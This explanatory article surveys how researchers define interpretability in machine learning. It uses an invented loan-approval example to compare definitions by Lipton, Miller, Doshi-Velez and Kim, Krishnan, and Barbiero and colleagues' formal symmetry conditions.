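# Can interpretability be defined mathematically, and when are simple models the most interpretable choice?

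## What does it mean to call a model interpretable?

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the degree to which a person can understand a model or its predictions. The subject developed as learned models came into use in lending, medicine and criminal justice, where a doctor, a judge or a rejected applicant may want an explanation as well as a prediction. Researchers mostly agree that interpretability matters, but they agree much less on what it is. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that many papers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas. Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026), in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, still needed a three-page table to list definitions from thirteen different works.

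### A model, its features and its error

A model is a function that turns inputs into a prediction. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) write it as $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is the set of parameters, the numbers that must be determined from data. Newton's law of gravity is also a model in this sense, and in their view a machine-learned model differs from it mainly in size.

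In supervised learning, a model's parameters come from examples with known answers. A bank, for example, has records of past loans that list facts about each borrower and whether the borrower repaid. A fact that the model uses as an input is called a feature. The error measures how far the predictions are from the recorded outcomes, for instance as the share of loans the model gets wrong. Training searches for parameter values that make the error small. The bank then measures the error again on loans it kept out of training, because a model can do well on its training examples by memorising them.

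Take an invented bank that uses three features: yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars, and the number of overdue payments in the past two years. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = 2 × income − 1 × debt − 15 × overdue payments

The bank approves a loan if the score is 50 or more. The three weights and the cut-off are the parameters. Dana, an applicant, earns $48,000, owes $20,000 and has two overdue payments. Her score is 96 − 20 − 30 = 46, so the model rejects her.

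A decision tree for the same decision is a set of yes-or-no questions:

- Does the applicant have more than one overdue payment?
  - If yes: is income at least $60,000? Approve if so, otherwise reject.
  - If no: is debt more than half of income? Reject if so, otherwise approve.

The tree also rejects Dana, but for a different reason. She has two overdue payments and earns less than $60,000. Another $2,000 of income would have raised her score to 50 under the linear model, but she would have needed another $12,000 under the tree. Paying off her debt would not have changed the tree's decision, because her path never reaches the question about debt. One fewer overdue payment would have been enough under either model.

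Models this simple have been built for real problems. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression (a linear score converted into a probability), and Lipton notes that the company cites interpretability as a motive. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, reproduce a list of rules that estimates the one-year risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm. The first rule assigns a risk of 58.9% to patients over 60 with hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body), the second assigns 47.8% to remaining patients with a cerebrovascular disorder, and so on. The model was learned from 12,586 patient records, yet it is only seven lines long, and its accuracy is competitive with that of other methods.

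### Readable models and post hoc explanations

Suppose the bank replaces both models with a neural network that combines two hundred features through many thousands of parameters. Anyone at the bank can print the parameters, but nobody can understand them. The bank can still offer Dana a post hoc explanation, which is produced after training for a model that is not itself readable.

In one common method, the bank makes many slightly altered copies of Dana's application, runs the network on each, and fits a small linear model to the outputs. This small model is usually sparse, meaning that it uses few features or has few non-zero parameters. It might show a large negative weight on overdue payments and almost nothing elsewhere. It describes how the network behaves near Dana's application, but it may be a poor description elsewhere, and even for Dana. An explanation's faithfulness, which Murdoch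 and colleagues call descriptive accuracy, is the degree to which it matches what the model does. The problem hardly comes up with the three-feature score or the tree, since the bank can show Dana the model itself.

The boundary between interpretable models and post hoc explanations is not sharp. In the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, Molnar (2025) points out that even a linear model needs some processing before it explains a prediction. Suppose the bank's average applicant earns $50,000, owes $15,000 and has 0.5 overdue payments, which gives an average score of 77.5. Relative to that average, Dana's income contributes −4 points, her debt −5 and her overdue payments −22.5. These add up to −31.5, the difference between her score of 46 and the average. She learns far more from this calculation than from the weights alone. The three contributions are also her Shapley values, which divide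 a prediction among the features. Practitioners usually class Shapley values as a post hoc method and apply them to models of any kind.

Dana wants to understand one prediction, while a regulator looking for discrimination wants to understand the model's behaviour over all applicants. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls the first kind of understanding local and the second global, and gives a rejected loan application as an example of the local kind. A model can allow one without the other. Molnar adds a case in between, where a reader can interpret parts of a model, such as a single weight among hundreds or one rule in a huge list, but cannot understand the whole. If he called any models "entirely interpretable", they would be very short trees and very sparse linear models.

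### Three definitions in words

Researchers often cite three short definitions of interpretability. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision", a wording he credits to Biran and Cotton. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, call a method interpretable if users can "correctly and efficiently" predict what it will produce. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability by what one can explain about a system or "present in understandable terms to a human".

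These definitions are nearly equivalent for the three-feature score, but not for the neural network. A loan officer can see why the score rejected Dana, work out its decision on the next applicant, and explain either decision to the applicant in plain words.

Suppose the officer has watched the network for a year and noticed that it rejects almost everybody with two or more overdue payments. She now guesses its decisions correctly 97 times out of 100, in a few seconds each, so by the standard of Kim and colleagues the network is highly interpretable to her. But if the network actually relies on postcodes, and overdue payments are merely common in the postcodes it marks down, then she is wrong about the cause of nearly every rejection. On Miller's definition, she understands very little. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally in *Actionable Interpretability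 Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that being able to predict a model's output is essential for interpretability but not enough, since a user who predicts well may still not understand the model's internal behaviour.

Conversely, people can have a good explanation of one of a model's decisions without being able to predict its others. Suppose the network rejects Dana, and the bank's staff rerun it on her application, changing one feature at a time. They find that one fewer overdue payment turns the rejection into an approval and that no other single change does. That is a good answer to why the network rejected her, particularly on Miller's account of explanation. Drawing on research in philosophy and psychology, he argues that people who ask why something happened nearly always mean why it happened rather than something else. Dana wants to know why the bank rejected her rather than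 approved her, and the staff's finding tells her. If she had asked why it rejected her when it approved her brother, she would need a different answer. Yet neither she nor the staff can say what the network will do with the next applicant.

Suppose the bank tells Dana that it declined her application because of her payment history. She understands this explanation, but it is false if the network actually based its decision on her postcode. The phrase "present in understandable terms to a human" does not exclude such an explanation. Miller describes a similar case, justification, which explains why a decision was good but need not describe how it was reached. Lipton worries that developers who tune explanations until users are satisfied will, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones.

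Doshi-Velez and Kim offer their dictionary-style definition as a starting point and want experiments to supply the working definitions. Two of their proposed tasks correspond closely to the rival definitions. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, as in Kim and colleagues' definition. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say what change to the input would alter the output, which is closer to Miller's idea of understanding a cause.

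Even a single definition may not settle which of two explanations is more interpretable. Kim and colleagues tested theirs in a pilot study in which people sorted animal photographs into groups, such as red fox and kit fox, after seeing different summaries of each group. People who saw typical examples together with unusual ones were right 87.5% of the time and took 1.37 minutes per question. Those who saw only typical examples were right 75% of the time and took 1.04 minutes. So the first summary did better on "correctly" and the second on "efficiently", and the definition doesn't specify how to weigh the two. The study had four participants, which Jitkrittum (2017) queried when presenting the paper to a journal club, so the percentages are weak evidence.

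The terms are also used inconsistently. Miller treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, while Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" for a property of a model's structure and "explainability" for whether someone can connect that structure to existing knowledge of the field. By their definition, Newton's law of gravity would be equally interpretable with any value of the gravitational constant. By the same reasoning, the bank's score would be just as interpretable if the weight on income were −2 instead of 2, although no banker could explain why higher earners should be worse risks.

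### Lipton's three senses of transparency

The definitions so far concern what a person learns. Lipton instead focuses on the model and distinguishes three ways it can be transparent.

The strictest sense of interpretability is simulatability, which is how well a person can work out a model's output from its input and its description. For Lipton, this means taking the input and the parameters and stepping through every calculation in reasonable time. Dana can do this for the linear score with a pencil. People may disagree about how much time is reasonable, but Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition keep that disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. He also notes that a tree's simulatability can depend on either the work needed for one prediction or the size of the whole model. A tree ten questions deep may contain 1,023 questions, but a prediction for any one applicant uses only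 ten of them, so the tree is easy to simulate by the first measure but not by the second.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. In the linear score, each overdue payment subtracts 15 points, which a borrower can understand without looking at the rest of the model. Decomposability depends on the inputs as much as on the formula. If the bank replaced income with an anonymous quantity that an earlier program had computed from fifty account statistics, the arithmetic would be no harder, but the weight would no longer mean anything to Dana.

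Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure, not the finished model. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks. Their training procedures worked very well in practice, but nobody could say in advance that they would work on a new problem. Such a guarantee may matter a great deal to an engineer who has to retrain a model every night, but it doesn't help Dana.

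A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose the bank computes 7 × income + 3 × debt + overdue payments and approves the loan if the last digit is odd. Dana's figures give 336 + 60 + 2 = 398, so the bank rejects her. Anyone can simulate this rule in half a minute, but no part of it means anything. Conversely, a linear model with ten thousand well-named features may be decomposable weight by weight but far too long for anyone to simulate. Lipton remarks that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. People count as interpretable, if at all, because they explain their decisions afterwards, and the processes that produce those explanations may be separate from the ones that produced the decisions.

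### Two disputes

Lipton's advice is that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense. Many researchers want more than that. Error is a number, so a computer can search for the model that makes it smallest, and they would like interpretability to enter the same search. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, write the wish down as an optimisation problem:

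$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta),\,y)\quad\text{such that } f \text{ is "interpretable" for } h$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the error, $y$ stands for the recorded outcomes, and $h$ is the target user, the person, group or machine for whom the model is meant to be interpretable. Everything in the line has an exact meaning except the word in quotation marks. They write that it is an open question what formal condition should replace that word, and they propose an answer.

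The first dispute is over whether any mathematical condition could define interpretability. Fairness and privacy offer some precedent for optimism, since research on both flourished, as Doshi-Velez and Kim observe, once those communities had formalised their criteria. Other researchers suspect, and some assert outright, that understanding varies too much with the person and the task for one formula to capture, so that only experiments with people can show whether a model is interpretable.

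The second dispute is about the condition practitioners impose most often, a limit on the number of features or non-zero parameters. They call a model that meets this limit interpretable. Because a computer can count features, the count is a convenient proxy, or measurable stand-in, for human understanding, but it may not be a good one. The bank's linear score and the rule about the last digit both use three features, so the count does not distinguish them.

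## Why do some researchers say no mathematical definition is possible?

Murphy (2023) writes in the textbook *Probabilistic Machine Learning* that there is "no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability, and there never will be", as Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025). Murphy's claim concerns the everyday sense of the word. Mathematical logic has had an exact definition of interpretability since the 1950s, but Barbiero and colleagues note that it rests on substantial assumptions and that nobody has used it to derive consequences for interpretable AI.

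Murphy may not have written the sentence himself. In his acknowledgements, he lists Doshi-Velez and Kim among the people who helped to write sections and chapters. He does not say which ones, but the book's thirty-page chapter on interpretability opens with "unknowns and under-specifications", the theme of Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 paper. According to the table of contents, the chapter also has a section on computational evaluation, which means checking whether a method has the desired properties, so whoever wrote the sentence was not against measurement.

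In their 2026 paper on symmetries, Barbiero and colleagues explain Murphy's view by saying that interpretability depends on the user and the task. The literature contains three other arguments for this view. Together, the four make a good case against a *universal* definition, but none of them shows that there "never will be" a mathematical definition.

### One word for several properties

A model can have one of Lipton's three kinds of transparency without the others. People also want interpretability for different purposes. Lipton lists trust, discovering causes, transfer to new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness.

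These purposes call for different kinds of understanding. One of Lipton's examples is a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated asthma patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, these patients would have lost the care that lowered their risk. A doctor could catch this by reading a single weight, without being able to simulate the whole model. A credit bureau worried about manipulation instead needs to know which features borrowers can change without becoming more likely to repay. For instance, borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits and spending as before. If trust only means confidence that the model will predict well, a low enough error is enough and interpretability is unnecessary.

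These researchers argue that no single formula can define interpretability, because the word covers several properties, a model can have any of them without the rest, and a single formula can capture only one. A weighted average of the properties would not help, because the right weights would differ between the doctor and the credit bureau.

The premises are well supported, but the conclusion still allows several formulas. "Size" has no single definition for parcels either, yet length, weight and volume are all exact, and a postal service can charge by any of them. Lipton himself wanted more specific definitions, and his follow-up, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), faults both the proponents and the detractors of interpretable machine learning for failing to specify them. Gambhir and colleagues also split the concept, listing access, openness, documentation and reproducibility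 as axes separate from the understanding of a model's mechanism. By that scheme, if the bank published every parameter of its neural network, the network would be open but as unreadable as before. The philosopher Räz likewise gives up on one homogeneous notion, though he hopes to keep the number of notions small.

### Understanding depends on the person and the task

Whether someone understands a model depends on what they know, how much time they have and what they want to find out. A universal definition would give each model the same rating regardless of these factors, so the rating would be wrong for some people.

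The task alone can change how interpretable a model is. Kim (2021), in *Interpretability*, a set of lecture slides, shows three joke decision trees about whether the pandemic is over. The first can be read at a glance. The third has 23 numbered nodes, several of which check whether there have been many lockdowns. A reader can still follow one case down to its answer, but it is much harder to answer Kim's questions about what the overall logic was and whether the tree relied on any one feature. Doshi-Velez and Kim add time pressure as another factor. A doctor at the bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist studying a large biological data set may have days. They also expect a user's experience to matter, since experts group details into larger units and can take in more at once.

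Other researchers describe interpretability in terms of the person trying to understand the model. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) treats a model's interpretability as proportional to how well a given person, called the judge, can understand its decisions from the model alone. The paper concludes that interpretability is subjective and domain-specific, and therefore eludes strict definition. NIST, the American standards agency, advised designers in 2021 to tailor a system's output to different types of users.

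Kim (2021), in *Interpretability for philosophical and skeptical minds*, sees a precedent in the philosophy of science, where philosophers spent decades looking for the one correct model of explanation. Carl Hempel took an explanation to be a deduction from laws of nature, and later models appealed to statistical relevance, causal mechanisms, or the unification of many facts under a few principles. Pragmatic theories, such as Bas van Fraassen's of 1980, instead hold that what counts as a good explanation depends on the context in which someone asks for it. Kim doubts that anyone will find a single best model of explanation "without context".

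These arguments rule out a score $I(f)$ that depends only on the model $f$, but not a score $I(f, h, t)$ that also depends on the target user $h$ and the task $t$. Whether a shelf is within reach depends on who is reaching, yet "no higher than the person's reach" is an exact definition that applies to everybody. Barbiero and colleagues answer Murphy in this way. Three of their four formal conditions refer to the user, so the same definition can give different results for different people. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) proposes something similar for whole industries. Experts in each field list constraints, and a model counts as interpretable in that field only if it meets all of them.

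However, nobody can apply the formula without first finding out what a given user can understand, and Barbiero and colleagues take those facts about the user as given. We can measure a person's reach with a tape measure, but we would have to test loan officers to learn what they can follow.

### Aims that nobody can write down

Doshi-Velez and Kim first ask why people want interpretability. People don't demand it of a machine that sorts letters by postal code. They think people can do without explanations when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when long experience has shown that a system works. In their view, people need explanations when the formal statement of the problem leaves something out.

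They call this incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. Engineers can put numbers on their uncertainty about a missile's position and reason with them, but a bank that cannot fully say what fair lending requires has nothing comparable to calculate. They give several similar examples. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. A clinic may use a system that optimises cholesterol control but ignores whether patients will keep taking the drug. Researchers who built word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, discovered only afterwards that they had encoded gender stereotypes. In such cases, a person who sees how the model works may notice what its objective left out.

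One can turn this into an argument that interpretability itself has no formula:

1. People need interpretability when they cannot fully write down what they want.
2. A formula for interpretability would have to specify what a person must understand about the model.
3. What the person must understand depends on the part of the aim that nobody has written down.
4. So the formula would have the same gap as the aim.

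In their 2017 paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim assert only the first step. The third step is the doubtful one. A microscope's resolution has an exact definition, although nobody can list in advance what biologists will see through it. Similarly, the bank could call a model readable if loan officers can predict its decisions and say which change to an application would reverse them. It could then hope that officers who can do this will notice whatever else is wrong. That definition would be exact even though the bank's aims are not. It might still be a bad one, since such officers could miss the network's reliance on postcodes. The unwritten part of the aim therefore makes it hard to choose a good formula, but it doesn't prove that a definition is impossible.

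Incompleteness also doesn't have to last, since researchers have formalised fairness and privacy. Kim concludes in the slides that interpretability may help with such aims while nobody can formalise them, and may become unnecessary once somebody has. To show that a mathematical definition is impossible, the argument would need an aim that nobody could ever formalise, but most of the examples are only aims that nobody had formalised yet. Scientific understanding may be the exception, because its goal is knowledge, and Doshi-Velez and Kim say that we have no complete way of stating what knowledge is.

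In *Why Interpretability*, a 2016 conference talk based on joint work with Kim, Doshi-Velez herself made a more hopeful comparison, likening the wish for interpretability to a wish for "good predictions". Wanting good predictions is reasonable but too vague to act on, so researchers replace that wish with exact measures such as sensitivity and specificity. For a lender, sensitivity is the share of defaulters that the model catches, and specificity is the share of good borrowers that it approves.

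Suppose the bank has 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 would default. A model that approves everybody is right 90% of the time, but its sensitivity is zero. A second model rejects 80 of the 100 defaulters and 180 of the 900 good borrowers. It is right only 80% of the time, but its sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. Which model is better depends on how much a default costs the bank compared with a lost customer. So there is no universal formula for good predictions, but nobody thinks the subject is beyond mathematics. Doshi-Velez wanted to divide interpretability in the same way, into distinct objectives, each with its own method of evaluation.

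The comparison with sensitivity and specificity fails in one respect, because both compare predictions with recorded outcomes. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning – A Brief History, State-of-the-Art and Challenges* (2020) that researchers have no correct explanation on record with which to compare a proposed one. Forward simulation avoids this problem by having people predict the model's output, which can then be compared with the actual output. But a computer can't calculate the result from the model alone, even when the measure has a fairly exact definition, such as "the share of decisions that a typical loan officer predicts correctly within a minute". Much of the disagreement about a "mathematical definition" seems to come from confusing whether a measure can be defined exactly with whether a computer can calculate it from the model. Interpretability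 could have an exact definition even if a training procedure could not optimise it.

### Measures that a model can meet without being understood

Another argument is that a computer can check only facts about a model, not whether anyone understands it. Someone could therefore build a model that meets a given measure of interpretability but that no one understands. If this is true of every measure, none of them defines interpretability.

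The bank's rule about the last digit is such a model for the number of features. Kim's slides describe a more surprising failure, which she found with Adebayo and others in 2018. A saliency map marks the pixels to which a network's prediction is most sensitive, and in a photograph of a bird it may pick out the bird convincingly. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, which made its predictions useless, and then made the maps again. For most of the methods they tried, the new maps resembled the old ones, both visually and numerically. A map that looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything cannot be a good account of what it has learned. In *Moving from mythos to diagnostics*, Chen, Li and colleagues make a similar but broader complaint that researchers optimise their methods for narrow technical objectives while claiming broad and often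 underspecified uses for them.

These cases refute particular measures, but only a general proof could rule out all of them. The cases can also help people who want a definition, because anyone who says a measure has failed is relying on some standard of understanding and may be able to write part of it down. The test with random weights, for example, is itself a formal condition, roughly that an explanation must change when the model's behaviour does. The argument is more persuasive as a warning about optimisation, since a measure may work well for sorting models that people built for other reasons but fail once models are trained to satisfy it.

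Experiments with people face the same problem. The loan officer who knew nothing about the postcodes would still pass a test of forward simulation. Kim warns that an even weaker test, in which users report that they like an explanation, "says nothing". The gap between measure and understanding is therefore a reason to check both formulas and experiments against the purpose the model is meant to serve, but no special reason to prefer experiments.

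### Krishnan's case for doing without the concept

The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2020), challenging the widespread agreement that machine learning has a "black box problem". She argues that "interpretability" and related words lack precise meanings when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a proposed technical property captures them. She also argues that people often want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justified decisions or the absence of discrimination, and should pursue those ends directly. In her view, interpretability is only one possible solution, and researchers who treat it as the problem itself overlook others.

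For example, if the bank wants to know whether its network penalises certain neighbourhoods, it can change the postcode on ten thousand applications and count how many decisions change. Nobody needs to understand the network to do this, and the result is more reliable than an officer's impression of how the network works.

Casper, an AI safety researcher, takes a similar position in the blog post *EIS II*, where he calls interpretability "a means to an end". He writes that he drafted a definition of an interpretability tool and then stopped caring about definitions. Grote is more moderate in *The Allure of Simplicity*, a paper about medicine. He thinks opacity is a problem insofar as it threatens efforts to ensure that a model works beyond the data it learned from and to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together. One strategy he examines is reliabilism, which holds that a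 model's record of being right can justify relying on it even if nobody understands how it works.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's incompleteness argument can serve as a reply to Krishnan, although they made it three years before her paper. People can pursue an aim directly only if they know what to test for. The bank would run its experiment on postcodes only if somebody already suspected them, and researchers found the stereotypes in word embeddings by looking. The argument seems right to the extent that serious failures are ones nobody has thought of, and it favours using interpretability to find problems. Once somebody has found a problem, a direct test is usually the better way to measure it.

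Sometimes people also want the explanation itself. A scientist who uses a model to understand a disease needs more than accurate predictions. A rejected applicant may need an explanation in order to object. Lipton, writing about European rules that would make automated decisions contestable, argued that useful explanations must present clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims and offer a way to have the decision changed if those claims are false. Even if an audit of ten thousand applications showed that the bank treats neighbourhoods equally, Dana would still not know which facts about her to dispute. Krishnan advises restating the discussion in terms of its ends *where possible*, which leaves some room for such cases.

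## Can interpretability be defined relative to a particular user?

The arguments against a universal definition do not rule out one that is relative to a particular user. In 2017, Dhurandhar and colleagues proposed a quantitative framework of this kind, called δ-interpretability. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), which classifies people by their role in a machine learning system, describes its own informal definition as compatible with theirs. The most developed attempt is a series of three papers that Barbiero and colleagues published between August 2025 and June 2026. They start from the idea that a user understands a model if she can reach its answers by her own reasoning, and add conditions where that idea falls short.

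### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose the bank has a small model with three yes-or-no features, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each stored as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. A loan officer thinks of the features in words, as "steady income", "low debt" and "no overdue payments". A translation, $\tau$, turns the model's codes into her words. Her reasoning is a function, $h$, that takes a description in words and gives the decision she expects.

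There are then two ways to get from an application to a decision in words. One is to run the model and translate its output. The other is to translate the application and let the officer work out the decision. In their August 2025 paper, Barbiero and colleagues call a model $m$ interpretable to the user $h$, via the translation $\tau$, if both routes always give the same result:

$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

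They call this condition inference equivariance and draw it as a square:

$$\begin{array}{ccc} X^{(m)} & \xrightarrow{\;\;m\;\;} & Y^{(m)} \\ \tau\downarrow & & \downarrow\tau \\ X^{(h)} & \xrightarrow{\;\;h\;\;} & Y^{(h)} \end{array}$$

The top row holds the model's inputs and outputs, and the bottom row holds the user's. One path from the top left goes right and then down, and the other goes down and then right. The diagram commutes if both paths give the same result.

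Suppose the model approves an application when at least two of the three answers are yes. The officer believes it approves when the first two are both yes.

| Steady income | Low debt | No overdue payments | Model | Officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve | **reject** |
| no | yes | yes | approve | **reject** |
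| yes | no | no | reject | reject |
| no | yes | no | reject | reject |
| no | no | yes | reject | reject |
| no | no | no | reject | reject |

They agree on six of the eight possible inputs. Barbiero and colleagues treat interpretability as a spectrum and would call this model partially interpretable to her.

The figure of six out of eight gives every kind of applicant the same weight. If most of the bank's applicants had a clean payment record and exactly one of the other two features, the officer would be wrong about most of them. We also can't tell much from the figure about what she believes. A second officer who thinks that only steady income matters also agrees with the model on six of the eight inputs, although he doesn't know that the other two features count at all.

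Pan and Zhang (2021) had already proposed a measure of partial agreement in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*. They treat the person and the model as two information-processing systems. The model is δ-interpretable by the person on a given input if their outputs differ by less than δ, and the degree $u$ is the share of inputs on which this holds. For both officers, $u$ would be 0.75.

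Their stricter version also requires each intermediate result of the model to match a step in the person's reasoning, in the same order, though the person may take extra steps in between. The relation is therefore asymmetric, and a person may be able to follow a model that could not reproduce all of the person's thinking. This version would exclude an officer who reaches the right answers by steps unrelated to the model's, whereas comparing outputs alone would not.

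### Too many inputs to check

With three features, anyone can check the whole table, but each extra yes-or-no feature doubles its length. An image of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has $2^{100}$ possible values, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. That is far fewer than the number of atoms in the observable universe, usually estimated at about $10^{80}$, though Barbiero and colleagues write that it is more and repeat the comparison in January 2026. The image would have to be 17 by 17 pixels to exceed that number. Their conclusion still holds, because a computer that checked a billion images a second would need about 40 trillion years to check every 10 by 10 image.

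However, a full check is necessary only for a guarantee. The bank could draw 300 applications at random and ask the officer to predict the model's decision on each. If she made no mistakes, the bank could be 95% confident that she would be wrong on at most about 1% of similar applications. The bank would learn little about unusual applications, and the officer would have to make 300 predictions. Barbiero and colleagues want a check that covers every input.

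Their remedy is to compare the user and the model on concepts instead of raw features. They assume that a small number of concepts, $C_1$ to $C_K$, contains everything in the input that matters for the output. In symbols, $I(Y;C) \approx I(Y;X)$, where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Once the concepts are known, no remaining detail $X_j$ adds anything:

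$$I(Y; X_j \mid C_1, \dots, C_K) = 0$$

Suppose the application form has 200 yes-or-no entries, but the model uses them only to work out whether the applicant has a steady income, low debt and no overdue payments. The $2^{200}$ possible forms then fall into eight groups, and the model treats all the forms in a group alike. If the officer sorts the forms into the same groups and agrees with the model about one form in a group, she agrees with it about all of them.

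That proviso leads to a second requirement. Following earlier work in logic, Barbiero and colleagues define a concept as a set of descriptions paired with a set of objects, where each set determines the other. The concept "red" consists of the word and all the red things in some collection. A translation is sound if it keeps the objects the same. Translating "red" as the Latin "rubrum" is sound, but translating it as "unum" (one) is not, because a red apple is not the number one.

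They then prove that, with $D$ raw features, a user can verify inference equivariance in fewer than $\exp(D)$ steps if and only if the output depends on the input through fewer than $D$ concepts, with a sound translation for each concept and for the output. The "if" part holds because $K$ yes-or-no concepts have at most $2^K$ combinations, so the user has at most $2^K$ comparisons to make. For the "only if" part, they argue that with $D$ or more concepts the table would again be too long.

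This second part assumes that checking means going through a table row by row, but algebra is sometimes quicker. For example, we can see without listing the forms that the rules "approve if at least 100 of the 200 answers are yes" and "approve if no more than 100 are no" agree on all $2^{200}$ of them.

A bigger gap is that the theorem assumes the model recognises a steady income, or the colour red, in the same cases as the user does. Somebody has to establish this, and there are as many possible forms and images to check as before. In practice, as Barbiero and colleagues note, developers train the model's concepts to match a reference, such as labels that people have given to examples, which again relies on a sample. So the theorem makes it much easier to check the step from concepts to decision, but not the step from raw input to concepts. The latter may be trivial for a bank with good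 records, since an overdue payment is already in the file, but it is most of the problem for images and text.

A user's predictions can agree perfectly with a model's decisions even if she misunderstands its inputs. Suppose the officer learns the model's true rule but swaps two of the three labels, taking the code for steady income to mean low debt and vice versa. Because the model only counts yes answers, she will still predict all eight decisions correctly. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Barbiero and colleagues give a similar example with digits and conclude that choosing the right translation takes additional information.

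If the bank explains its neural network post hoc with a small substitute model, the definition requires two squares to commute, one between the network and the substitute and one between the substitute and the officer. An officer who understands the substitute perfectly may still be wrong about the network.

### From one condition to four

Barbiero and colleagues grant that any function is interpretable in principle, because some translation and some user will always make the diagram commute. For example, if a translation turns both "approve" and "reject" into "a decision", a user who always answers "a decision" is never wrong. Requiring a sound translation rules this out, since the approved applicants and the applicants who received a decision are different groups of people. But it doesn't rule out a user who can run a network with 200 features in her head, and the network would be interpretable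 to her. The equation therefore excludes no model on its own, and all the restrictions come from assumptions about the user's vocabulary and powers of reasoning.

The January 2026 paper, which holds that predicting outputs is essential but not enough, turns these assumptions into conditions of their own. It calls them symmetries, because each says that something stays the same under a certain transformation:

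- Inference equivariance: the user can reach the model's outputs by her own reasoning.
- Information invariance: the model can work from a much smaller summary of the input without losing anything relevant to the output.
- Concept-closure invariance: translations between the model's concepts and the user's are sound.
- Structural invariance: the model belongs to a class of functions that the user can reason about.

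Barbiero and colleagues define interpretable models as those that satisfy all four, and they present it as a hypothesis that four are enough.

Only the last condition is really new. The paper illustrates it with a model that tends to output yes when exactly one of two features is present. A student who can only add up weighted points cannot represent this rule. The score would have to be above the cut-off when either feature appears alone, and below it when neither or both appear. But in any linear score, the two single-feature scores have the same total as the scores for neither and both, so the first two cannot both be above the cut-off while the other two are both below it. A researcher who can also apply a correction when both features are present can represent the rule, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

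In the August version, $h$ was the inference the user actually makes. The January version instead gives each user a set of mental models that she is able to hold, and only one of them has to match. The officer's rule agrees with the bank's model on only six inputs, but if she could learn the rule "at least two out of three", the first condition is fully satisfied for her. This is closer to ordinary usage, since people call a textbook understandable before a given student has read it, but it is harder to test. We can find out what the officer believes today by asking her eight questions, but it would take much more to show that nobody could ever teach her a matching rule.

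Barbiero and colleagues treat sparsity as just one way of discarding irrelevant information and, like linearity, as one of several structural properties that may suit a given user. Having few features is therefore not enough to make a model interpretable. For example, they consider a decision tree uninterpretable if it tests individual pixels, because a pixel is not a concept that anyone reasons with.

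### The Standard Interpretable Model

In the June 2026 paper, Barbiero and colleagues take the optimisation problem that had the word "interpretable" in quotation marks and replace the word with equations. Their theory, the Standard Interpretable Model, is a procedure for turning assumptions about a user into constraints on a model. They compare the assumptions to Euclid's postulates because a different set would give a different but equally consistent theory. They work out the case of a user with a fixed vocabulary, a meaning for each word and limited reasoning ability, and they adopt three premises.

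The first is that the model and the user mean the same thing by each concept. Formally, whenever the user ranks one object above another on some concept, the model must rank them the same way, though the exact scores don't matter. In a small simulation, Barbiero and colleagues trained one network to reproduce a set of concept scores and built another to preserve their order. The first network had the smaller average error but reversed the order of more pairs, so a low error did not guarantee that the model had kept the concept's meaning.

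Under the second premise, predictions depend on the shared concepts and on nothing else. If a change to the input leaves every concept as it was, the output must also stay as it was. For a smooth model, the constraint is

$$1 - \frac{\lVert Q_c^{\top} Q_f \rVert_F^2}{\operatorname{rank}(\nabla_z f)} = 0$$

Here $Q_f$ describes the directions in which a small change to the input affects the output, and $Q_c$ describes the directions in which it affects the concepts. The left side is 0 when the output responds only in directions where the concepts also change, and 1 when the two sets of directions are at right angles.

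This condition improves on a test of prediction alone. The officer who guessed 97 of the network's 100 decisions from overdue payments would pass a prediction test, even though the network relied on postcodes. But changing an applicant's postcode changes the network's decision without changing the number of overdue payments, so the network fails this condition if postcode is not among the shared concepts.

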